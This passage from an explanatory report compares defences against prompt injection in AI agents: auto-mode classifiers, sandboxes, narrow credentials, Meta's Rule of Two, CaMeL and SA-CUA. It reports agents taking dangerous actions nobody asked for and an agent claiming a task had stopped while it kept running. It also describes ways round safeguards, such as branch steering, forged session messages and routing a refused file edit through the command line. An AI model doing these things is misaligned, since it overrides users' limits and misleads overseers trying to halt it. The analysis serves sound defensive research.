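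Anthropic publishes the most detail, but its browser test omits the setup used by Claude Cowork users without auto mode. Cowork always runs with probes, even when auto mode is off. The test covers the model with no safeguards, which no Cowork user has, and the model with auto mode, which only some have, but not the model with probes alone. In computer use, probes alone blocked less than a third of the attacks that worked against Opus 4.8, so the browser test's zero success rate may not apply to Cowork users without auto mode.

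The card's section on prompt injection also gives no figure for how often auto mode blocks legitimate actions. That rate affects safety as well as convenience, because people tend to switch off a filter that keeps interrupting their work.

### Whether browser injection is solved

The Decoder's headline emphasizes Opus 5 and is based on the finding that no attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios. The article explains that this result depends on auto mode, and that the success rate for Opus 5 without it is 3.7%. Auto mode also brought the rate to zero for Mythos 5 and close to zero for Opus 4.8, so any credit for solving the problem in this test should go to the safeguards around the model rather than Opus 5.

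OpenAI had been more pessimistic seven months earlier, when it wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It compared the attack to online scams, which persist because the people behind them adapt. Resistance has improved a great deal since then. The two companies' claims are still compatible, because Anthropic measured how its safeguards performed against certain attacks, while OpenAI was predicting how future attackers would respond to better defences.

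Zero successes would not rule out a small risk, even if attackers never adapted. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent might face, the true share of scenarios with a success could be as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Anthropic selected the scenarios, so that limit may not hold outside the test.

Attackers who adapt to the filters are a bigger concern. In *The attacker moves second* (2025), which Anthropic cites, Nasr and colleagues found that attacks adapted to particular defences defeated many defences whose original tests had reported attack success rates near zero. Auto mode is newer and combines two filters, so the finding doesn't prove that it would fail in the same way. But its reported attack success rate of zero is convincing only to the extent that the attackers in the test had the opportunity to work around those filters.

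Anthropic describes its browser test as adaptive, but does not say whether the testers could revise their attacks with auto mode switched on. If they developed the attacks against models without it, they had no reason to look for weaknesses in auto mode. Similarly, in the coding test, Shade was trained on the same scenarios against earlier models before it was used against Opus 5, so its low success rate does not show how well Opus 5 would resist an attacker trained against Opus 5 itself.

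Rehberger's August attack on Claude Code suggests how much refining an attack beforehand can matter. It succeeded in most of a small number of runs with Opus 5. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported a success rate of 0.56% per attempt for the same model in coding without safeguards. The two results measure different things because Rehberger had refined his attack before those runs, but users would also face the attack in its refined form.

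Auto mode blocked nearly every attack in a demanding test, including hundreds that worked against the models alone, which is an advance on the safeguards of 2025. This evidence supports a narrower claim than The Decoder's headline, and does not yet show that browser injection is solved. Better evidence would come from letting outsiders attack auto mode directly and revise their methods over weeks. In July, Anthropic was still setting up a bug bounty, which would reward people for finding flaws by attacking Opus 5 itself.

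## Isolation, permissions and approval

If the supplier's injected instruction gets past both the model's training and the filters, the damage depends on what the agent can do next. Several defences limit that damage without having to recognise the attack, so they can also work against new attacks. They also make the agent less useful. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by 11 researchers who openly accept this loss and whose designs deliberately stop agents from "solving arbitrary tasks".

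### Sandboxes and separate machines

The operating system or a virtual machine enforces a sandbox's limits, so they still apply when the model is misled. If the purchasing manager's agent ran in a sandbox that held only the proposal and the team's folder, it could not read the manager's other files, whatever the proposal contained.

Sandboxes differ in how much of the agent they enclose. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that Claude Code's sandbox covers the commands the agent runs and the programs those commands start. Claude's file tools and the add-ons that connect it to other services run outside the sandbox, but a user who turns it on could easily assume that it contains everything. A separate virtual machine can enclose the whole agent, but it doesn't protect accounts the agent has signed in to.

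The main drawback of sandboxing is upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the host breaks the isolation. Sandboxes can also fail. TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* describes a test of four sandboxes, including two of the consultancy's own, against six kinds of attack. None blocked every attack, but all were better than no sandbox.

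### Network limits

An agent that can contact only a few approved addresses has fewer ways to send out stolen files or download a malicious program. This restriction suits an agent that works on a fixed set of files but is much less practical for one that has to research suppliers on the open web.

Attackers can also use the approved routes. In an example from *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), an injected instruction can make an agent that is allowed to send email include confidential data in a plausible message. Claude Cowork had the same weakness when it could reach Anthropic's service and an attacker had an account there.

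### Narrow, short-lived credentials

Credentials can limit what an agent does inside a service it is allowed to reach. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends that a company create a token for each task, tied to the agent and to the person who requested the work. The agent's software exchanges the token for a short-lived credential that works with one service for one purpose. The service checks each action against that purpose. For example, a coding agent could propose a change to a project but not approve it.

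OpenAI illustrates the idea with an agent that processes invoices and notices that the firm's document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The agent may be allowed to pay that vendor, and the amount may be within its limit, but renewing the subscription means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. A spending limit would allow the payment, while a credential restricted to approved invoices would block it.

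Such credentials require a system to issue them and services that support fine-grained permissions, and they do not help when an agent works in the manager's signed-in browser. Even a narrow credential allows harm within its scope, such as paying a fraudulent invoice that somebody has already approved. Li and colleagues found that when coding agents passed work to sub-agents, the sub-agents inherited the parent's permissions, so one handling a small subtask could have the permissions granted for the whole job.

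### Lists of trusted folders

A list of trusted folders lets an agent follow the instruction files in the user's own projects and ignore those in a project copied from a stranger. The user has to do little more than answer one question per folder. But trusting a folder also means trusting files that arrive in it later, as in the Downloads-folder case.

Recording where each file came from would be more precise. In one research system, described below, a file downloaded from the internet stays untrusted whichever folder it is in. If applied to instruction files, that rule would have excluded one that a website planted in Downloads. It would also have excluded a legitimate file that a colleague shared through a website, until somebody vouched for it.

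### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a way to decide which limits an agent needs. It identifies three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

Until models can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions, Meta advises that an agent do at most two of three things in one session: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or private data, and make changes or communicate externally. An agent that needs to do all three should not work autonomously, and a person or another reliable check should approve its actions. The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but Meta's third condition includes changes of any kind, so the rule also covers deleted records and unwanted purchases.

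| Meta's example | Property it restricts | How |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | C | A person confirms each booking or payment, and the agent visits only addresses supplied by trusted sources |
| Web research assistant | B | The browser starts without any signed-in accounts |
| Internal coding agent | A | A filter admits material only from approved authors |

An agent can also change which of the three properties it has during a session. Meta describes an agent that browses the web without access to internal systems, then loses its outside connections before gaining that access. Those connections must stay off because the text from the web is still in the model's input, and reconnecting the agent would give it all three properties at once.

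The rule gives less protection with some pairs of properties than with others. An agent with A and C has no private data to steal, but an injected instruction could still make it post abuse or submit false forms. An agent with A and B could give the manager a false summary that leads the firm to choose the wrong supplier. Meta is aware of the second problem and says the rule addresses only the most serious consequences. A bigger difficulty for office work is that many tasks need all three properties. The rule then depends on human approval, and Meta notes that a compliant design can still fail if, for example, a user blindly confirms a warning.

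### Protections that operating systems have and agents lack

Li and colleagues argued in October 2026 that defences of this kind surround an agent but leave its interior unprotected. Operating systems are designed on the assumption that any program might be hostile, and they keep programs away from each other's data and from the system's own controls. Agent developers have instead treated the model as a cooperative component. Of the 116 mechanisms in the comparison, only 11 had carried over to agents with their protection intact.

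They judge protections against an old standard from computer security, the reference monitor, which is a component that checks every attempt to use a resource. Nobody should be able to bypass it or tamper with it, and people should be able to verify that it works. A rule written in the model's instructions meets none of these requirements, because the model may disregard it.

Li and colleagues then ran 13 experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, covering 25 mechanisms whose enforcement was unclear from the documentation. Sixteen results matched their analysis, seven made it more precise, and two showed partial protection where they had expected none. Many checks applied to only one tool. When the file-editing tool refused to write to a file, the agent could still make the change through the command line. All three agents accepted a forged entry in a saved session as a message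 from the user. An agent could also report that it had stopped a task while the underlying program kept running, a problem for anyone trying to halt a hijacked agent.

The experiments tested whether boundaries held, not how often attackers get past them, and they did not cover agents that work through a browser or a screen. An outer sandbox can also make up for some of the gaps, for example by blocking the same file change at the command line. But an operating system can give two programs different permissions because they run separately, whereas a single agent reads both the manager's request and the supplier's text. To give the request and the text different permissions, a developer has to divide the agent into parts that read different things.

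### CaMeL: planning without reading

In 2023, Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A planning model has the tools but reads only the user's request, while a reading model handles untrusted content and has no tools. The reading model stores what it finds under a label, which the planning model can pass along without seeing the content.

Google DeepMind researchers found a flaw in this design and addressed it in CaMeL, published in 2025. Willison (2025) explains the flaw using the researchers' example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The planner never sees the notes, so they cannot change its plan. But the reader has to find the address in them, and an attacker who had altered the notes could make the reader return a different address.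 The agent would then send the document to the wrong person, even though its plan had not changed.

CaMeL therefore adds a checker. Suppose the purchasing manager asks the agent to email the firm's standard questions to the contact named in the supplier's proposal.

1. The planner turns the request into a short program that opens the proposal, finds the contact's address and sends the questions. It does this before anything has read the proposal.
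2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it needs the address, it calls the reader, which must return an email address and nothing else.
3. The interpreter tags the address with its source. Anything derived from the proposal carries the same tag.
4. Before the email goes out, the interpreter compares the tags with the firm's rules. If the rules allow email only to known recipients and this address is new, it asks the manager.

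The tags do part of what Hardy wanted capabilities to do, and CaMeL's designers also call them capabilities. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that the rules can block some unsafe behaviour even if the plan is corrupt, because they apply to the agent's actions. Willison welcomed a defence that did not rely on another model to spot attacks, since an attacker can succeed with the 1% of attacks that a 99% accurate filter misses.

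The CaMeL paper says that prompt injection is not fully solved. Somebody has to write the rules and keep them up to date, and strict rules lead to frequent approval requests. The model that reads the untrusted document can also return a false price or delivery date without breaking any rule. The design works less well when the untrusted document contains the steps the agent has to follow, as when a manager asks it to register with a supplier by following page three of the supplier's document.

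*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect a group of them. An injected instruction that one agent reads can influence the steps another agent takes, because neither agent's protection covers the messages between them.

### Adapting CaMeL to a screen

The original CaMeL worked with tools that each have a fixed purpose, such as sending email. A click might open a menu or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer, and a planner without access to the screen cannot determine which.

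*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) proposes a solution in which a planner writes a single plan, with branches for the situations the agent might encounter, before anything reads the screen. As the plan runs, a reader describes the current screen, and another model call answers yes or no to whether the description meets a condition the planner set, such as whether a cookie notice is visible. The interpreter then follows the matching branch. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for the office-style tasks used in earlier work. Roughly half of each plan was fallbacks that a given run never used.

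An injected instruction cannot add an action to such a plan. This guarantee, called control-flow integrity, comes from the design, so it holds however persuasive the text is. An attacker can still deceive the reader and so influence which branch of the plan the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their tests, a misleading advertisement sent the agent to an attacker's website. They tried two extra safeguards, a comparison with the page's underlying code and a second model's opinion, and attacks got past both. They also left out CaMeL's rules on data, because applying a rule about clicks would require knowing what each click does.

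The design also made agents less capable. Foerster and colleagues tested it on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks that RedTeamCUA also draws on. The table covers the tasks that each agent apparently completed without the defence, since the number of tasks in each set matches the agent's undefended score.

| Agent | Tasks completed without the defence | With it, one attempt | With it, at least one success in five attempts |
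|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 25 (42%) | 39 (65%) |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 22 (29%) | 48 (63%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28%) | 62 (57%) |

The design retained up to 57% of a leading model's performance when given five attempts (the last figure in the table), but only 28% with one. A user could not simply run the agent five times and keep the best result, because something would have to identify the successful run, and the failed ones might already have changed files or sent messages. The undefended agents were also limited to 15 steps. Claude scored 38% under that limit, but its published score with 50 steps was 58%, so the defence might reduce performance more in normal use.

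Foerster and colleagues also report an improvement of up to 19% for small open models. That figure is based on giving UI-TARS three attempts with the defence. On a single attempt, UI-TARS did slightly worse with the defence (22.0%) than without it (24.4%). The defended version also used a separate planning model, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

### A screen with the untrusted parts covered

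*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes SA-CUA, a system that lets the planner see the screen but masks whatever an outsider could have written. It starts with everything masked, then uncovers the parts that only the operator of the site or program can change, such as menus and toolbars. A language model proposes rules for what to uncover on each type of page, based on the page's structure with the text removed, and ordinary software applies them. Anything without a rule normally stays masked, so a gap in the rules makes the agent less useful without reducing its safety.

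The planner can ask a separate reader for a value from a masked area, such as the name of a software package that a forum post recommends, but it receives only a placeholder. Before the agent can use the value in a consequential action, SA-CUA must confirm it against a trusted source, such as the user's request, a contact book or a public package registry. The value does not influence the check, so an attacker can make the check fail but cannot get a value of their choice approved. This check replaces many of the questions that earlier designs asked the user. SA-CUA also returns vague requests to the user before it starts, because a task such as "follow the instructions on screen" gives it nothing to check against.

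The benchmark has 185 tasks with attacks and 135 ordinary tasks without. Of the tasks with attacks, 42 are adapted from WASP, a test of web agents, and the agent can finish them without reading the injected instruction. Another 65 come from RedTeamCUA and mix the injected instruction with steps the agent needs. The other 78 are new. In these, the attacker replaces a value the task depends on, for example by posing as a colleague from a similar email address. The table gives results with GPT-5.6 Luna as the planner and one run per task.

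| Result | Unprotected agent | CaMeL for computer use | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, WASP tasks | 7.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacks that succeeded, RedTeamCUA tasks | 38.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacks that succeeded, replaced values | 38.5% | 0% | 0% |
| User's task completed, WASP tasks | 97.6% | 73.8% | 100% |
| User's task completed, RedTeamCUA tasks | 98.5% | 27.7% | 81.5% |
| User's task completed, replaced values | 60.3% | 29.5% | 69.2% |
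| Ordinary desktop tasks completed (36) | 58.3% | 8.3% | 38.9% |
| Ordinary web tasks completed (99) | 91.9% | 19.2% | 49.5% |

SA-CUA and the CaMeL version both stopped every attack, but SA-CUA completed far more of the users' tasks. Both also stopped every attack in three runs of each task with a smaller planner, Qwen3.8-27B. But SA-CUA still completed only about half as many ordinary web tasks as the unprotected agent.

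Much of that loss probably comes from the masking. Seip and colleagues checked 160 hand-labelled screens and found that SA-CUA exposed none of about 6,500 pieces of untrusted free text. But with the rules GPT-5.6 Luna wrote, it also hid 62% of the trusted items. The design also makes some tasks impossible. For example, an agent asked to buy a laptop in good condition often has no trusted information about the condition, only the seller's description.

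CaMeL did worse in Seip and colleagues' comparison than in Foerster and colleagues' own tests. It kept about a seventh of the unprotected agent's performance on the desktop tasks, compared with more than a quarter on a single attempt with Claude in the earlier study. Seip and colleagues used their own software, prompts and models, and Foerster and colleagues had found that the planner and its prompt strongly affect the result. The comparison also used only 36 tasks, which adds more uncertainty.

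SA-CUA protects against outside manipulation but not against disclosure, so the agent might still put confidential information in a public post. It accepts GitHub as a source for checking values, although strangers can publish there. It also used 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, or 4.2 times with caching, which reuses the parts of the input that stay the same.

Seip and colleagues also tried ten of their harder attacks on Claude models with Anthropic's usual safeguards. Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task, while Sonnet 5 twice sent a sales report to an impersonator. For everyday work, Opus 5 seems to combine safety and usefulness better than SA-CUA does. But zero successes in ten attacks is consistent with a true success rate as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level, and training cannot guarantee that a model will resist every attack. The stricter designs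 make most sense where one failure would do serious damage and the steps are predictable, such as paying approved invoices.

### Approval and automatic modes

Several of these defences eventually rely on the user's judgement. Meta's rule requires approval when an agent has all three properties, and CaMeL prompts the user when an address is unfamiliar. They then depend on people noticing bad requests, which the novices in Zhang and colleagues' simulation mostly did not do.

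People who use agents all day see so many requests that they stop reading them. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high rate alone does not prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work. They may have been correcting the approach more often than looking for danger, yet the difference suggests that people pay more attention to one plan than to many separate steps. A design that fixes the plan in advance, like Foerster and colleagues', gives users a single plan to review.

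Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, whose classifier decides in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate did not change.

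Only six testers refused a command that auto mode would have allowed. Requiring both approvals would therefore have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is barely better than auto mode alone. But the testers were working in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have checked less carefully than a manager about to pay a large invoice would.

Auto mode adds a check for the many users who had already bypassed permission prompts, fully or partly. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode with no permission checks, and about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval. These rules were often so broad that they allowed nearly anything.

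Anthropic's auto mode uses a classifier to approve actions, which removes a safeguard for users who would have reviewed them carefully. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not Claude's own explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read, so none of these can influence it directly. In the March tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, which were caused by overeager agents, not attacks. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

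In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. If auto mode's classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic found serious unintended harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

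### Who has to contain the risk

*Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Rehberger got an attacker's code to run in up to 80% of attempts against Claude Code in auto mode in August 2026, and that Anthropic replied that the behaviour was as designed. Willison later agreed with a reader that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model had not followed malicious instructions from the website. Better resistance to injected instructions might therefore not have helped, though the distinction matters little to someone whose computer has run the code.

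*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi, 2026) argues that auto mode does not replace running an agent in an isolated environment and monitoring it. Anthropic does not claim that it does. The company says auto mode reduces risk without eliminating it, and still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Rehberger and Anthropic agree on much of the technical question but differ over what a product should do for people who have never changed its settings.

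OpenAI states that whoever deployed an agent "remains responsible for the outcome". It divides the practical work by who runs each part. A company that runs its own agents controls their credentials and the environment they run in. If a provider runs the platform, it must secure the service and protect any credentials it stores, while the company still decides what the agent may access and when a person must approve its actions.

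This division is reasonable for a company with security staff but works less well for an individual, who is both deployer and user and may not know what a container is. After Rehberger's attack, Willison advised running unattended coding agents in a container, virtual machine or sandbox, restricting their network access, monitoring them, and keeping credentials out of their reach. A professional programmer can do this, but most people who use an agent to tidy a folder cannot. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, admits that he has trouble with security policies too.

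In Anthropic's own experiment, fewer than one tester in seven refused a clearly dangerous command. This weakens the case for relying on users, because advice to review important actions will protect only the unusually careful ones. The developer also chooses the default settings, and can ship a sandbox that is already switched on. But the developer cannot know that a certain folder holds a rival's confidential quotation, or that the firm using the agent never pays a new account without a phone call. Only the firm can set those limits, and only if the product offers the controls.
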